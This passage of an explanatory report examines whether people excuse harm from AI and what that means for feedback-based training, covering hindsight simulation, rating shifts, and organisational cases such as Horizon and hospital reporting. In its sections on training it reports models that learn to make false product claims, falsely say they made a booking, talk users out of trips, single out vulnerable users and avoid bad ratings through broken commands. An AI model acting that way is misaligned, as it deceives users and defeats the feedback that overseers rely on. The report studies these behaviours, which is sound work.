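Some people do more than stop using a product. Carro and Lagnado mention two American families who blame chatbots for a teenager's suicide and have sued the companies. Sewell Setzer died in 2024 and Adam Raine in 2025. Setzer had formed an intense emotional attachment to a Character.AI chatbot and Raine to ChatGPT, and both had told the chatbots about their suicidal thoughts.

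In both cases, people other than the user brought the complaint. A teenager deeply attached to a chatbot may be the least likely person to report it, and in the worst cases the user has died. Overseers then depend on relatives, who have no choice of their own to defend and strong reasons to find out what happened. This is a serious objection to the idea that users' excuses will keep harm hidden, but it applies best to harms that other people can see. Lawsuits also take years and require evidence of what caused the harm, which is often hard to get when several people and systems were involved.

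People also complain in public about much smaller failures. Mittal and colleagues collected 163,487 Reddit posts about AI agents, written between January 2025 and June 2026. They used a language model to search for posts in which an agent had mishandled a task, for example by going beyond its instructions or falsely claiming to have finished. The model identified 4,367. The true number is probably higher, because they set the search to avoid false alarms, and in a check it missed about a third of the failures. One user complained of having to watch an agent so closely that the work took several times longer than doing it alone.

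Such posts show that plenty of people criticise AI while continuing to use it. They can't show how common this is, because people are more likely to write about a dramatic or infuriating failure than a dull one.

### Has anyone tested the idea directly?

No study appears to have measured a shift in how people rate harm from AI after it really happens. Viana et al. and Beacock et al. talked to people about real failures, but had no record of those people's earlier standards and no unaffected judges to compare them with. The experiments on blame and regret had suitable comparison groups, but the harm was imaginary. People clearly do give reasons for continuing to use AI after it fails them, but we don't yet know whether they judge the harm more leniently than they would have beforehand.

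The closest comparison comes from Mittal and colleagues, who showed 73 experienced users of AI agents a series of possible failures. For each one, participants said whether it had happened to them, how serious it would be and how easy it would be to notice. Participants who had experienced a failure thought it was easier to notice than did participants who found it plausible but hadn't experienced it.

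This shows that affected and unaffected people can judge the same failure differently, but not that experience changed anyone's mind. Suppose an agent deletes files from two people's computers, and only one of them notices. That person will say that it has happened to them and was easy to spot, while the other will say that it has never happened to them and may add that it would be hard to spot. Their answers would differ even if neither had changed their standards. The participants also thought that the most serious failures were the hardest to notice, so the people who could tell researchers most about serious harm may often not know that they have anything to report.

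## Training AI on ratings given after the outcome is known

When people don't notice a harm, a developer could tell them how things turned out before asking for a rating. Fran would rate the advice after learning about the exit charge, and Nadia after seeing the gardener's receipts. Liang and colleagues turned this idea into a training method, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS), and tested the result on 200 people. Their study is the strongest case for hindsight feedback, and one of the few to record how people rate an AI assistant both before and after learning that it failed them.

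### Why immediate ratings reward false optimism

At the end of a conversation, people can judge advice only by predicting what will come of it. Liang and colleagues call the result of this prediction the foresight value:

$$V_{\text{foresight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim b}\,[EU(s, z)]$$

Here $s$ is the state of the world when the conversation ends, and $z$ is the person's state of mind, which affects what they do next. $EU(s, z)$ is the utility they can expect from then on. The average is taken over $b$, the person's own beliefs about the world, which the assistant may have just changed.

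The hindsight value has the same form but replaces those beliefs with $W$, the predictions of a model of the world that the conversation has not influenced:

$$V_{\text{hindsight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim W}\,[EU(s, z)]$$

The assistant can still affect the hindsight value by changing what the person does, but it can't raise it just by making the person more hopeful.

Suppose a television without 8K resolution costs $1,000. It is worth $600 to a shopper, but would be worth $1,600 if it had 8K. If the assistant admits that it doesn't, the shopper doesn't buy it and gains nothing. If the assistant says that it does, the shopper might be 95% sure of it and expect to gain 0.95 × $600 − 0.05 × $400, or $550. The false claim therefore has a higher foresight value than the truth, $550 compared with zero. Its hindsight value is a loss of $400, which is worse than the zero from telling the truth.

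Training on immediate satisfaction does seem to have this effect. *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) measured how often a small model, Llama-3-8b, told customers that the cheapest product had the feature they wanted, before and after such training. When the product lacked the feature, false claims rose from 11.8% to 67.9% of cases. When the product information didn't mention the feature, unsupported claims rose from 20.9% to 84.5%. Tests of the model's internal probabilities suggested that the training had weakened the connection between the facts and what the model told customers, without making it much more confused about those facts.

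### How hindsight simulation works

Waiting for real consequences would be slow, and it would be unethical to expose people to serious harm just to collect their ratings. RLHS therefore simulates the consequences. In the main experiments, a larger language model played the customer, predicted the outcome and judged the service:

1. The simulated customer has a requirement, such as 8K resolution, and talks to the chatbots of two shops.
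2. After each conversation, the customer buys one of three products or nothing.
3. The larger model generates the outcome, for example that the television turns out not to have 8K.
4. The judge considers the conversations and the outcomes, and picks the shop that gave better service.
5. Training makes the assistant more likely to give answers like those of the preferred shop.

The version that Liang and colleagues call RLHF leaves out the third step, so the judge decides without knowing the outcome. No human gave ratings during training in either version.

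Satisfaction ratings and true utility were both measured from −1 to 1. For true utility, buying a product that didn't meet the requirement scored −1, and buying nothing scored 0. Buying the cheapest suitable product scored 1, and a suitable product scored less if a cheaper suitable one was available. In one set of simulations, the assistant trained on immediate feedback had an average satisfaction rating of 0.97 but a true utility of −0.71. The assistant trained on hindsight feedback had a rating of only 0.41 but a true utility of 0.18. Hindsight training still worked when the small assistant model itself simulated the outcomes, with a true utility of 0.12.

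Liang and colleagues also prove that, in theory, more hindsight makes comparisons more accurate. If a rater sees $N$ steps of the outcome, the error in comparing two assistants is at most

$$\frac{\gamma^{N+1}(r_{\max} - r_{\min})}{1-\gamma}$$

where $\gamma$ is the weight given to each later step relative to the one before, and $r_{\max}$ and $r_{\min}$ are the best and worst possible rewards for a single step. If $\gamma$ is 0.9 and these rewards differ by 1, the limit on the error falls from 9 with no hindsight to about 1.1 after 20 steps and 0.05 after 50.

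But the proof, too, treats preferences as fixed. If people grow more forgiving over time, waiting longer may not help. Raters might not have seen all of the harm after a week, but by the time they have, perhaps after a year, they might judge it more leniently.

### The study with 200 people

Liang and colleagues then tested the trained assistants on people recruited online. Each participant received a shopping requirement and used an assistant to find out about three products whose features were hidden. Half used an assistant trained with RLHF, and half used one trained with RLHS. After deciding whether to buy, participants rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether their product met the requirement, while those who hadn't bought anything received no new information. Everyone rated the service again, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the product.

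| Measure | RLHF | RLHS |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Hindsight rating (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret (share who returned the product) | 0.64 | 0.23 |

The two assistants received almost equal immediate ratings, so a developer relying on those ratings would have had no reason to prefer the better one. Among people who used the RLHF assistant, immediate ratings had no detectable correlation with true utility. Hindsight ratings clearly favoured the RLHS assistant.

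The RLHF group's average rating fell by 1.09 points once buyers knew the outcome, which counts against the idea that people readily excuse a bad result. Buyers had chosen the product themselves and could have excused it by deciding that 8K resolution didn't matter much after all. Because the average includes people who bought nothing and had no new reason to change their rating, the disappointed buyers probably lowered theirs by more than 1.09 points.

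But participants in the study had little to excuse. The researchers assigned the requirement for an 8K television, so participants may never have wanted one. They spent no money of their own, and they could return the product. The median participant finished the study in just under five minutes, which leaves no time for adaptation and little for dissonance. Someone who has lived with an expensive mistake for a year might respond differently.

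Ratings can also fall when there has been a rating shift. A disappointed buyer who lowers a rating from four stars to three may still be rating one star too high. The study could not check for this because it had neither outside judges nor a record of earlier standards.

### Later ratings in everyday use

*Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence from people's own conversations with an AI assistant. Eight people used a browser extension for two weeks. It prompted them for ratings after conversations about topics such as homework, shopping and travel, and again when they opened an email that seemed related. This produced 71 pairs of ratings, on average 44 hours apart.

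| What people rated | Ratings that rose | Ratings that fell |
|---|---|---|
| Trust | 8 | 32 |
| Relevance | 18 | 36 |
| Accuracy | 3 | 20 |
| Clarity | 0 | 29 |
| Harmfulness | 15 | 0 |

Most of the changes were for the worse, including every change in the harmfulness rating. One participant lowered their rating after confidently telling colleagues about a workplace policy that ChatGPT had described, then learning from one of them that the policy no longer existed.

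The sample is tiny, though, and only the change in trust was statistically significant, barely (p = 0.045). More than two-thirds of the conversations were about homework, where the stakes are usually modest. One participant said the repeated surveys had made them more critical of the assistant's praise, so the surveys themselves may have lowered some ratings. Two days is also a short time to come to terms with a loss. But the study found no sign that people generally judge an assistant more kindly after using its answers.

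Delaying ratings helps only if raters find out what happened in the meantime. *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) describes a three-week experiment with 1,364 people. Some regularly discussed personal problems with an assistant that agreed with them, and others with a neutral one. Those whose assistant agreed with them found their conversations more helpful throughout the study, but ended up slightly less satisfied with their contact with other people (5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70).

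The participants may never have connected the two. If so, their ratings would still mislead a developer, even though they weren't excusing the assistant. After its problems with sycophancy, OpenAI promised to give heavy weight to long-term user satisfaction. In this experiment, satisfaction ratings would have favoured the agreeable version even after three weeks.

Familiarity can also affect late ratings. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) report a five-day study of 992 people who sought relationship advice. They found that repeated use changed people's views of an assistant's competence and usefulness more than personalisation did. A developer could mistake such a change for evidence of how the advice had turned out.

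### How large would a rating shift have to be?

Even if people excuse harm, hindsight ratings could still show which of two assistants is better. That depends on how many people each assistant harms and how much those people raise their ratings.

Let $F_1$ be the average rating that the better assistant would get from users who know the outcome and keep to their earlier standards, and let $F_2$ be the same for the worse one. Suppose they harm shares $h_1$ and $h_2$ of their users, and every harmed user raises their rating by $s$. The ratings that the developer sees are then $R_1 = F_1 + h_1 s$ and $R_2 = F_2 + h_2 s$, so the better assistant's apparent lead is

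$$R_1 - R_2 = (F_1 - F_2) - (h_2 - h_1)s$$

The better assistant stays ahead as long as the true gap, $F_1 - F_2$, is greater than $(h_2 - h_1)s$. If both assistants harm the same number of people, the shift cancels out.

The shopping study can illustrate this if we assume its hindsight ratings contain no shift and use regret as a measure of harm. The true gap is then 3.71 − 2.65 = 1.06 points, and the difference in harm is 0.64 − 0.23 = 0.41. The lead disappears when $s$ reaches 1.06 / 0.41, or about 2.6 points.

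| Shift per harmed user | RLHF rating | RLHS rating | Lead of RLHS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.65 | 3.71 | 1.06 |
| 0.25 | 2.81 | 3.77 | 0.96 |
| 1 | 3.29 | 3.94 | 0.65 |
| 2 | 3.93 | 4.17 | 0.24 |
| 2.6 | 4.31 | 4.31 | 0 |

The essay experiment on cognitive dissonance would suggest a shift of about 0.25 points, which would hardly matter here. Even if everyone excused harm as generously as Alan, who gave two stars too many, RLHS would still score higher.

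These figures are only illustrative. Regret is a rough stand-in for harm, because only buyers could return a product, and someone might return a suitable one or keep an unsuitable one. Real users would also shift their ratings by different amounts, and nobody can give more than five stars.

The calculation suggests why a reversal would be unusual. If the two assistants differ only in the harm they cause, a shift of 2.6 points removes the whole rating penalty for harm, and harmed users rate the service as highly as if nothing had gone wrong. The worse assistant would get the higher rating only if harmed users rated the service even higher than that.

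The worse assistant could win more easily if it had some other advantage. If it were so pleasant to use that everyone gave it half a star more, the true gap would be 0.56, and a shift of about 1.4 points would close it.

A developer can also make a mistake even if it ranks the assistants correctly. For example, a developer that investigates only assistants scoring below 3.5 would investigate the RLHF assistant if its score rose by one point, but not if it rose by two.

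The formula also assumes that users of both assistants shift by the same amount. If only the RLHF assistant's users excused the harm, a shift of 1.06 / 0.64, or about 1.7 points, would close the gap. An assistant that helped its users find excuses could produce this kind of difference between the two groups.

### Could training reward excuses?

Suppose Alan tells the assistant that its advice cost him $3,000. It could reply that it was wrong about the exit charge and explain how to complain. Or it could tell him that the bond was a poor product and that he is better off without it. If people who read the second kind of reply give higher ratings a year later, training on those ratings will make such replies more common, even if nobody intends it.

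The general problem is that a system can earn a good rating either by giving people what they want or by changing what they want. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, analyse it by letting a person's preferences, $\theta$, change over time, partly in response to the AI system. The developer then has to decide whose preferences count. Two of the options are

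$$U_{\text{initial}} = \sum_{t} v(x_t \mid \theta_0) \qquad U_{\text{final}} = \sum_{t} v(x_t \mid \theta_H)$$

$x_t$ is what happens at step $t$, including what the system does, and $v(x_t \mid \theta)$ is how good that seems to someone with preferences $\theta$. The first sum values every step using the preferences the person started with, and the second uses those they ended with at time $H$.

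In one example from Carroll and colleagues, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories that would turn him into a believer. Before he converts, Bob rates being shown them at −100, but as a believer he would rate it at +100. If each step is scored by Bob's view at the time, the system loses 100 on the first step and gains 100 on every later one, so its total is positive from the third step. If only his final view counts, the total is positive from the first step, because the converted Bob approves of that step too. Carroll and colleagues therefore describe judging by final preferences as a "carte blanche for influence incentives".

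Ratings from people who have lived through the outcome come close to this second sum. Ruth's four stars reflect her belief, already formed when she gave the rating, that the friendship was ending anyway. If an assistant had encouraged that belief, training on her rating would reward the assistant for doing so.

Judging an AI by people's initial preferences can also hold them to preferences that are bad for them. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although he would hate the life once he had it. A system that served only his original ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there. A therapy chatbot that served only a user's initial preferences could likewise permanently reinforce unhealthy ways of thinking. Earlier standards are useful for measuring how ratings shift, but they would make a poor goal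 for an assistant if nobody could ever revise them.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible goals and find a serious flaw in each. The most cautious one permits only behaviour that every version of the person would consider at least as good as inaction. In cases like Bob's, this rules out every action the system could take.

### How training amplifies a small preference

An incentive has an effect only if training acts on it. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) prove when this happens. The paper focuses on answers that agree with a user's false belief, but its first theorem covers any type of answer. In its simplest form, the theorem implies that light training makes a type of answer more common if the reward model gives it a higher average score than the alternatives. The effect of stronger training can depend more on the few answers with the highest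 scores.

Suppose the untrained assistant responds to complaints like Alan's with an excuse 20% of the time and an admission 80% of the time. The reward model scores every excuse at 1 and every admission at 0. In the standard idealised version of RLHF, training multiplies the probability of each answer by $e^{\beta r}$, where $r$ is its score and $\beta$ is the strength of training, and then rescales the probabilities to add up to one. The share of excuses becomes

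$$\frac{0.2\,e^{\beta}}{0.2\,e^{\beta} + 0.8}$$

This is 40% when $\beta$ is 1, 65% when it is 2 and 83% when it is 3. The training process would have no excuses to amplify if the model never produced any, and it would make excuses rarer if raters preferred admissions.

The main question is therefore whether raters prefer an excuse or a frank apology, and none of this work measured that. People often like an assistant that agrees with them. When Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try three unlabelled assistants, 54.6% chose to continue with the agreeable one. But a person who has just lost money may find an excuse insulting and might rate a frank apology higher.

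### What models have learned from user feedback

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) ran the closest experiments, reported in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They trained small language models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, a user was unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. The researchers programmed the simulation so that users who tried it had a good experience, which could raise their ratings in the rest of the conversation. The model learned to leave out the risks, and many more users went ahead.

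This shows that training can reward a model for leading people into harm they later approve of, but not that real people would approve. Williams and colleagues call the setting unrealistic, and the approval came from a pleasant experience rather than from excusing the harm.

In another of their settings, the model's behavior was closer to an excuse. The assistant had to book a trip, but the booking tool always failed, and users gave bad ratings when they heard about the error. The model learned to say that it had made the booking. Using a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data stopped the lying, but the assistant began to talk people out of their trips, with questions such as "are you sure you want to go to New York with this weather?" The assistant was giving users a reason not to want the trip it had failed to book.

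Such behaviour could be hard to detect. In a setting that resembled therapy, only 2% of the simulated users would reward harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise these users from clues in the conversation and behaved well with almost everyone else. Its scores on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity did not get worse. If only a few people welcome excuses, an assistant could learn to offer them only to those people.

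Williams and colleagues also found that the trained models, when asked to justify a harmful answer, reliably "post-hoc rationalize" it as harmless. A user who returns to ask what went wrong might get the same kind of excuse.

The models and users in these experiments were artificial, but companies now train on real reactions. Cursor, which makes a coding assistant, turns its users' interactions into rewards and can produce an updated model every five hours. According to a summary on daily.dev, this led users to keep the assistant's edits 2.28% more often and send 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages. But the model also learned to avoid negative rewards by producing broken commands, and to put off edits by asking unnecessary questions. Neither is an excuse, but both show that a model trained in a real product can learn to avoid bad ratings without doing better work.

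Whether people keep an edit is a better guide in one respect, since it depends on what they do, while other methods rely on what they write. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) describes a method that learns from a user's next message. The model recalculates how likely each word of its earlier answer would have been if it had already been given that message. Words that become less likely probably contributed to the problem. If a user writes "I said YES or NO only", the method discourages the long answer. But if Alan wrote that losing the bond was for the best, the method would have little basis for discouraging the bad advice.

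### Simulated outcomes and outside raters

RLHS avoids part of this problem because the judge hasn't bought the television or spent a year with it, and so has no choice to defend and no loss to get used to. This would also be true of human raters who read about simulated outcomes. The judge also gets information about harms that the customer might never have noticed.

The timing also helps, because in RLHS the conversation ends before the outcome appears, so the assistant can't comfort the customer afterwards. It can only offer excuses in advance, such as saying that hardly anyone can see the difference between 8K and 4K. The judge reads the conversation, so an excuse like this could still influence the verdict. But it can't change the simulated outcome, as long as the model that generates the outcome doesn't see the conversation.

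Simulation can also reduce the effect of luck. Ed's leaking roof made bad advice look good, but if the year after that advice were simulated a thousand times, the roof would leak in only a few of the simulations.

A judge who knows the outcome may still lack the facts needed to rate the assistant's advice. In one failure that Liang and colleagues report, a customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. The assistant mentioned only a $950 model, although a $770 one also had them. The customer bought the $950 model, which did have adjustable racks, so a judge who sees only the outcome of that purchase has no reason to object. Liang and colleagues also tested a version that reveals the full facts about every option, but a developer can do this only when it has those facts.

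Nobody can look up what will happen to Ruth's friendship the way they can look up a product's features in a shop's table. A simulation might or might not predict that her friend would find the message cold. Outside raters would also have to guess how much the friendship mattered to her. Joel's raters might consider the loss of his Polish very serious or trivial, depending on how they feel about languages.

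Liang and colleagues compared their simulated judge with people, and it preferred the same shop as the majority in all ten scenarios. But those people were also shopping for products they didn't need, so the comparison can't show how well a simulated judge would assess the loss of a friend. The researchers suggest tailoring simulated outcomes to each user's goals and tolerance for risk. A developer could ask users about these before the assistant gives any advice, and would then also have a record of their standards from before any harm.

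## How organisations classify harm, and what incident reports miss

Before an incident report is written, somebody has to decide that an event was a harm and that the AI system helped to cause it. That decision is usually made by someone who works for an organisation such as a hospital, a bank or the company that built the system. Even if the harmed person describes the event accurately, the organisation may not classify it as a harm the AI helped to cause, and an overseer who reads only the reports won't learn of it.

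### From a harm to a report

Suppose a group of clinics uses an AI system to write the letters that patients take home after an operation. The letters sometimes leave out a medicine, and over a year this harms 1,000 patients. Before a report about one of them can reach a regulator, the staff have to do four things:

1. They notice that something went wrong, for example that a patient stopped taking a blood thinner and had a clot.
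2. They count it as harm, rather than as an ordinary complication of surgery.
3. They attribute it to the AI system, rather than to a rushed doctor or a forgetful patient.
4. They file a report.

If $H$ is the number of harms, and $n$, $c$, $a$ and $f$ are the shares that pass each step, the number of reports is

$$R = H \times n \times c \times a \times f$$

The table gives invented figures for two years in which the letters harm the same number of people. In the second year, the staff have begun to excuse some of the harm.

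| Step | Share passing, year 1 | Harms left | Share passing, year 2 | Harms left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noticed | 60% | 600 | 60% | 600 |
| Counted as harm | 50% | 300 | 40% | 240 |
| Attributed to the AI | 50% | 150 | 50% | 120 |
| Filed | 20% | 30 | 20% | 24 |

The letters are as bad as before, but the regulator receives 24 reports in the second year, down from 30 in the first, so harm seems to have fallen by a fifth.

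The size of the apparent fall depends on which harms the staff excuse. If the extra 60 harms they excuse are all mild, and they would have reported only 5% of them anyway, reports fall only to 27. But staff who have stopped minding the harm may also be slower to suspect the AI and less willing to fill in a form. If the shares for the three later steps each fall by a fifth, the regulator receives about 15 reports.

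The regulator receives few reports mainly because staff don't notice harms or don't report them, rather than because they excuse them. In the first year, staff never notice 400 of the harms, and they don't file reports on 120 of the 150 that they trace to the AI. A shorter form that raised the filing rate from 20% to 25% would bring the second year's total back to 30, and nobody could tell from the totals that anything had changed.

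People can fail at the last two steps without excusing anyone. Lean Blog's *Hospitals Still Miss Half of Patient Harm Events* (2026), by the consultant Mark Graban, describes a hospital laboratory that lost three specimens in one day. The hospital first concluded that the technologist needed retraining, but the laboratory's director looked further and found short staffing, an artificial deadline and no agreed way to tell colleagues that the team was short-handed. A clinic manager could similarly retrain the doctor who signed a bad letter and never examine the software. Staff may also fail to file reports. Graban cites research by Ethan Burris, who found that employees stay silent because they are afraid or think speaking up is futile. Staff who have seen earlier reports change nothing may decide that another isn't worth filing.

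### How warnings become normal

The organisational psychologist Karl Weick argued that when something surprising happens, people in organisations usually act first and then look for an explanation plausible enough to let them carry on, whether or not it is accurate. The explanations they already have partly determine what they can notice.

One of Weick's examples is child abuse. In 1946 the American radiologist John Caffey described children with fractures that their parents' accounts didn't explain. Doctors didn't settle on a name, "battered child syndrome", until 1962, and laws requiring them to report it soon followed. Many doctors had assumed they would already know if parents were injuring their children on such a scale. They had seen the injuries but had no category for them. Staff at the clinics could be in the same position if their reporting form has boxes for falls and infections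 but none for a faulty letter.

Weick also thought that public commitments create blind spots. If operators have announced that a gauge is broken, he wrote, the last thing they will consider in a crisis is that it is working. This resembles dissonance reduction, but the commitment may belong to a whole team, and a new employee can inherit it without choosing it.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan's 1996 book on the space shuttle Challenger is the best-known account of how an organisation can get used to danger. Challenger broke up 73 seconds after launch in January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had leaked past the rubber seals, called O-rings, in a joint of one of its booster rockets. Engineers had first found gas damage to an O-ring in 1981, after the shuttle programme's second flight, although the design didn't allow for any.

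Vaughan found that engineers then repeatedly discovered signs of danger, officially acknowledged that the risk had increased, studied the evidence and decided that the risk was acceptable. Each time, the shuttle flew again. Each safe return seemed to confirm their decision, and the damage they had accepted became the standard for judging the next case. She called this the normalization of deviance. In her view, the people involved were mostly following NASA's rules for accepting risks.

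The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the commission that investigated the accident, explained the flaw in this reasoning. On one flight, gas had eaten into a ring to a depth of a third of its radius. Officials claimed a safety factor of three because the ring could have lost three times as much before it failed. Feynman compared the ring to a bridge beam that cracks a third of the way through under a normal load. He argued that the uncracked part is not a safety factor, because the engineers designed the beam not to crack at all.

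A rating shift is easier to check in the shuttle case than in the case of Alan and his savings bond, because NASA had written down its earlier standards. An investigator can compare what the design originally allowed with what officials later accepted. But a change of standard isn't automatically an excuse. Engineers ran tests between flights, and an organisation that learns a supposed danger is harmless ought to relax its standard. The O-ring decisions look worse because the damage varied from flight to flight in ways that nobody fully understood. Not everyone had come to see the danger as normal, either. The night before the accident, engineers at the company that made the boosters argued against launching.

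Experiments suggest that people often mistake a near miss for a success. Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley asked business students, NASA staff and space contractors to judge an imaginary manager who had skipped a review and left a possible design flaw uninvestigated. The manager made the same decisions in all three versions of the story. In one, the spacecraft worked. In another, the flaw caused a problem, but the craft survived because the sun happened to be in the right position. In the last, the sun was in the wrong position and the craft was lost. People rated the manager about as highly after the near miss as after the success, and much lower after the failure.

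This is outcome bias in the manager's favour, because the flaw did appear and only luck prevented a disaster. The bias can also affect later decisions. In related experiments, people who knew about earlier near misses chose riskier actions than people who didn't.

The effect depends on how people interpret the event. In later work by Tinsley, Dillon and Matthew Cronin on hurricanes and similar hazards, people became less cautious when a near miss seemed to show they were safe, but more cautious when it included a reminder of how close they had come to harm, such as a tree that fell on a neighbour's car. A clinic that records "patient noticed the missing medicine" might conclude that its safeguards work. If it records "patient nearly went without a blood thinner", it is more likely to check its letters.

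Managers may also have put money and reputation into the system. In a 1976 experiment, the psychologist Barry Staw asked 240 business students to play a company executive. Some chose which of two divisions would receive $10 million, while the others were told that a predecessor had already chosen. All of them then learned how the chosen division had done and split another $20 million between the two. When the division had done badly, students who had chosen it gave it about $13 million, while those who had inherited the decision gave it roughly $9 million.

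Staw called this escalating commitment and explained it as an attempt to justify the first decision. The students were spending imaginary money. Putting more into a struggling division can be sensible, but that was equally true for the students who had inherited the decision, so it doesn't explain the difference between the groups. The manager who persuaded the clinics to buy the AI system is therefore probably not the best person to decide whether a patient's clot was a complication.

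### The Post Office and Horizon

Horizon, the accounting software that Fujitsu supplied to Britain's Post Office, calculated how much money each branch should have. It was not AI, but it harmed thousands of people while the Post Office insisted that it worked, and the evidence about how this happened is unusually detailed.

According to the first volume of the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry's report (2025), the Post Office began installing the Horizon IT system in about September 1999, when some Fujitsu employees already knew that bugs could make it show losses that had never happened. If Horizon wrongly calculated that a branch should hold £5,000 more than was in the till, the Post Office treated the £5,000 as missing and held the postmaster, who ran the branch under contract, liable for it.

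From 2000 to 2013 the Post Office also used this data to prosecute postmasters and their staff in England and Wales, and other authorities brought cases in Scotland and Northern Ireland. Courts wrongly convicted many hundreds of people. Some went to prison or became bankrupt, and families said the accusations had driven relatives to suicide. By mid-2025 about 10,000 people were eligible for compensation.

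The people Horizon harmed did not excuse it. They began complaining almost as soon as the system arrived and complained more forcefully over the years, and Members of Parliament took up their cause. Of the four steps, attribution was the one that failed. Everyone noticed the shortfalls and agreed that they were serious, but the Post Office blamed the postmasters instead of the software.

That mistake was hard to detect because it led people to discount the evidence against it. Anyone who assumed Horizon's figures were always right took a shortfall to mean that money was missing, and a postmaster who blamed the computer sounded like a thief making excuses. A conviction could then seem to confirm the figures. Postmasters also had good reason not to report a shortfall, since the report could be used as evidence against them.

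In 2009 postmasters formed a campaign group, and about 555 people joined a court case against the Post Office. In December 2019, twenty years after the first installations, Mr Justice Fraser ruled in their favour. The Law Gazette reported that he compared the Post Office's denials to claiming that the earth is flat, and described an "institutional obstinacy" that it had maintained "regardless of the weight of factual evidence to the contrary".

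Employees with different beliefs about Horizon would have sent the postmaster the same letter, so rationalization is only one possible explanation for it. An employee who had heard only that Horizon was reliable could have sincerely believed it. Another might have known about a bug but talked themselves into thinking it couldn't have affected the branch in question, which would be rationalization. A third might have known that the data was unreliable and said the opposite, which is concealment.

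The inquiry has found that a number of senior and less senior Post Office employees "knew or, at the very least, should have known" that the first version of Horizon could make such errors. Its finding on the version that replaced it in 2010 is firmer: a number of employees at both companies knew. Yet throughout the first version's life the Post Office "maintained the fiction" that its data was always accurate. Employees who only should have known may have sincerely believed that, but maintaining a fiction sounds more like concealment. The inquiry has yet to publish its detailed findings on who knew what. Williams (2026) wrote in July, in *Progress Update from Sir Wyn Williams*, that the other five volumes were still some months from completion and that he was sending warning letters to the people and institutions he expected to criticise.

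One email shows how hard it can be to tell whether people believe a mild description of a problem or are using it to conceal the problem. In July 2013 Paula Vennells, then the Post Office's chief executive, told a colleague that she had asked her husband for a "non-emotive word" for bugs and defects that "happen as a matter of course". He suggested "exception or anomaly". The Post Office then began to call known defects "exceptions", according to the BBC's *Post Office*, a report on the inquiry's hearings.

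The email is evidence of deliberate presentation, because a person who wants a gentler word for bugs must know that there are bugs. The Independent reported that Vennells admitted an attempt to "manipulate language". But the email doesn't prove that she thought the bugs had caused the postmasters' losses. Every large computer system has defects, and someone can know this and still believe, wrongly, that they are harmless. In his full answer, her husband had warned that such an anomaly appears only in unforeseen circumstances. In a hearing of the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2024), a lawyer accused her of taking the part that suited her and ignoring the danger in the rest. She replied that she and the Post Office should have said "bugs".

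There is also stronger evidence that people may have lied. Henderson Chambers' *High Court critical of approach to evidence in Post Office litigation* (2020) reports that the judge in the 2019 case sent the papers to the Director of Public Prosecutions because he was so concerned about the truthfulness of evidence some Fujitsu witnesses had given in earlier proceedings.

The difference affects what will help an overseer. A manager who sincerely trusts the software may change course when an outside expert demonstrates the bug. Someone who is hiding the bug already knows about it, so the overseer needs the power to demand documents. Someone who is rationalizing may respond to a demonstration only by finding a new reason why this branch was different.

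The new word could also stay in use after the people who chose it had left. A support worker who joined the Post Office in 2014 and learned to record "exceptions" might never have asked whether the exceptions were harming anyone. That worker would not have been abandoning an earlier standard or concealing anything.

### What American hospitals leave out

Hospitals provide better figures on how they classify harm than any AI company does, because researchers can check hospital incident reports against patients' medical records. The inspector general of the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS OIG) has done this twice.

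In the more recent study, reviewers examined the records of 770 Medicare patients who had left hospital in October 2018. Medicare is the public insurance programme mainly for people over 65. The reviewers found 299 events in which medical care had harmed a patient, and asked the hospitals whether their incident reporting or other surveillance systems had captured them. The hospitals answered for 266. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* (2025) states that, of those 266 events, hospitals had captured 94, or about 35%, and failed to capture 49%. The inspector general couldn't tell whether the other 16% had been captured.

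The hospitals also explained why they had missed events. According to TechTarget's *Half of patient safety events, patient harms go unreported*, which quotes the main report, staff considered 46% of the missed events a normal part of care, such as known complications and side effects, rather than harm. Staff couldn't separate another 20% from the patient's underlying disease, and for 16% they said that recording such events wasn't standard practice. So roughly 60 of the 266 cases, a little under a quarter, went unrecorded because staff didn't count them as harm.

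The HHS inspector general's earlier study, *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012), found that hospitals had missed 86% of events. The two studies counted different things, so the fall from 86% to 49% does not necessarily show a great improvement.

| | 2012 report | 2025 reports |
|---|---|---|
| When patients left hospital | October 2008 | October 2018 |
| Events with an answer from the hospital | 293 | 266 |
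| Where an event had to appear | Incident reporting systems | Incident reporting or other surveillance systems |
| Captured | 14% | 35% |
| Not captured | 86% | 49% |
| Unclear | None | 16% |

The later study's broader definition of a captured event makes a large difference. Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems* reports that reviews of medical records flagged 54% of the captured events and real-time patient monitoring flagged 40%. The 2012 report treated record reviews as separate from incident reporting systems, but it counted specialised systems such as infection logs among them, so the two definitions overlap. The later study also categorised unclear cases separately. If hospitals had missed all of them, the figure for missed events would be 65%.

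The share of events that hospitals are known to have captured rose from 14% to 35%, but nobody can tell how much of the rise came from better reporting and how much from counting more systems. The inspector general seems right to say only that the new figure "suggests improvement".

Both studies show how strongly classification affects what an organisation learns. In the 2012 study, hospital administrators put 62% of all events in the category that staff had probably not seen as reportable. The reasons they gave included the following, as shares of all events:

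| Why staff probably didn't see the event as reportable | Share of events |
|---|---|
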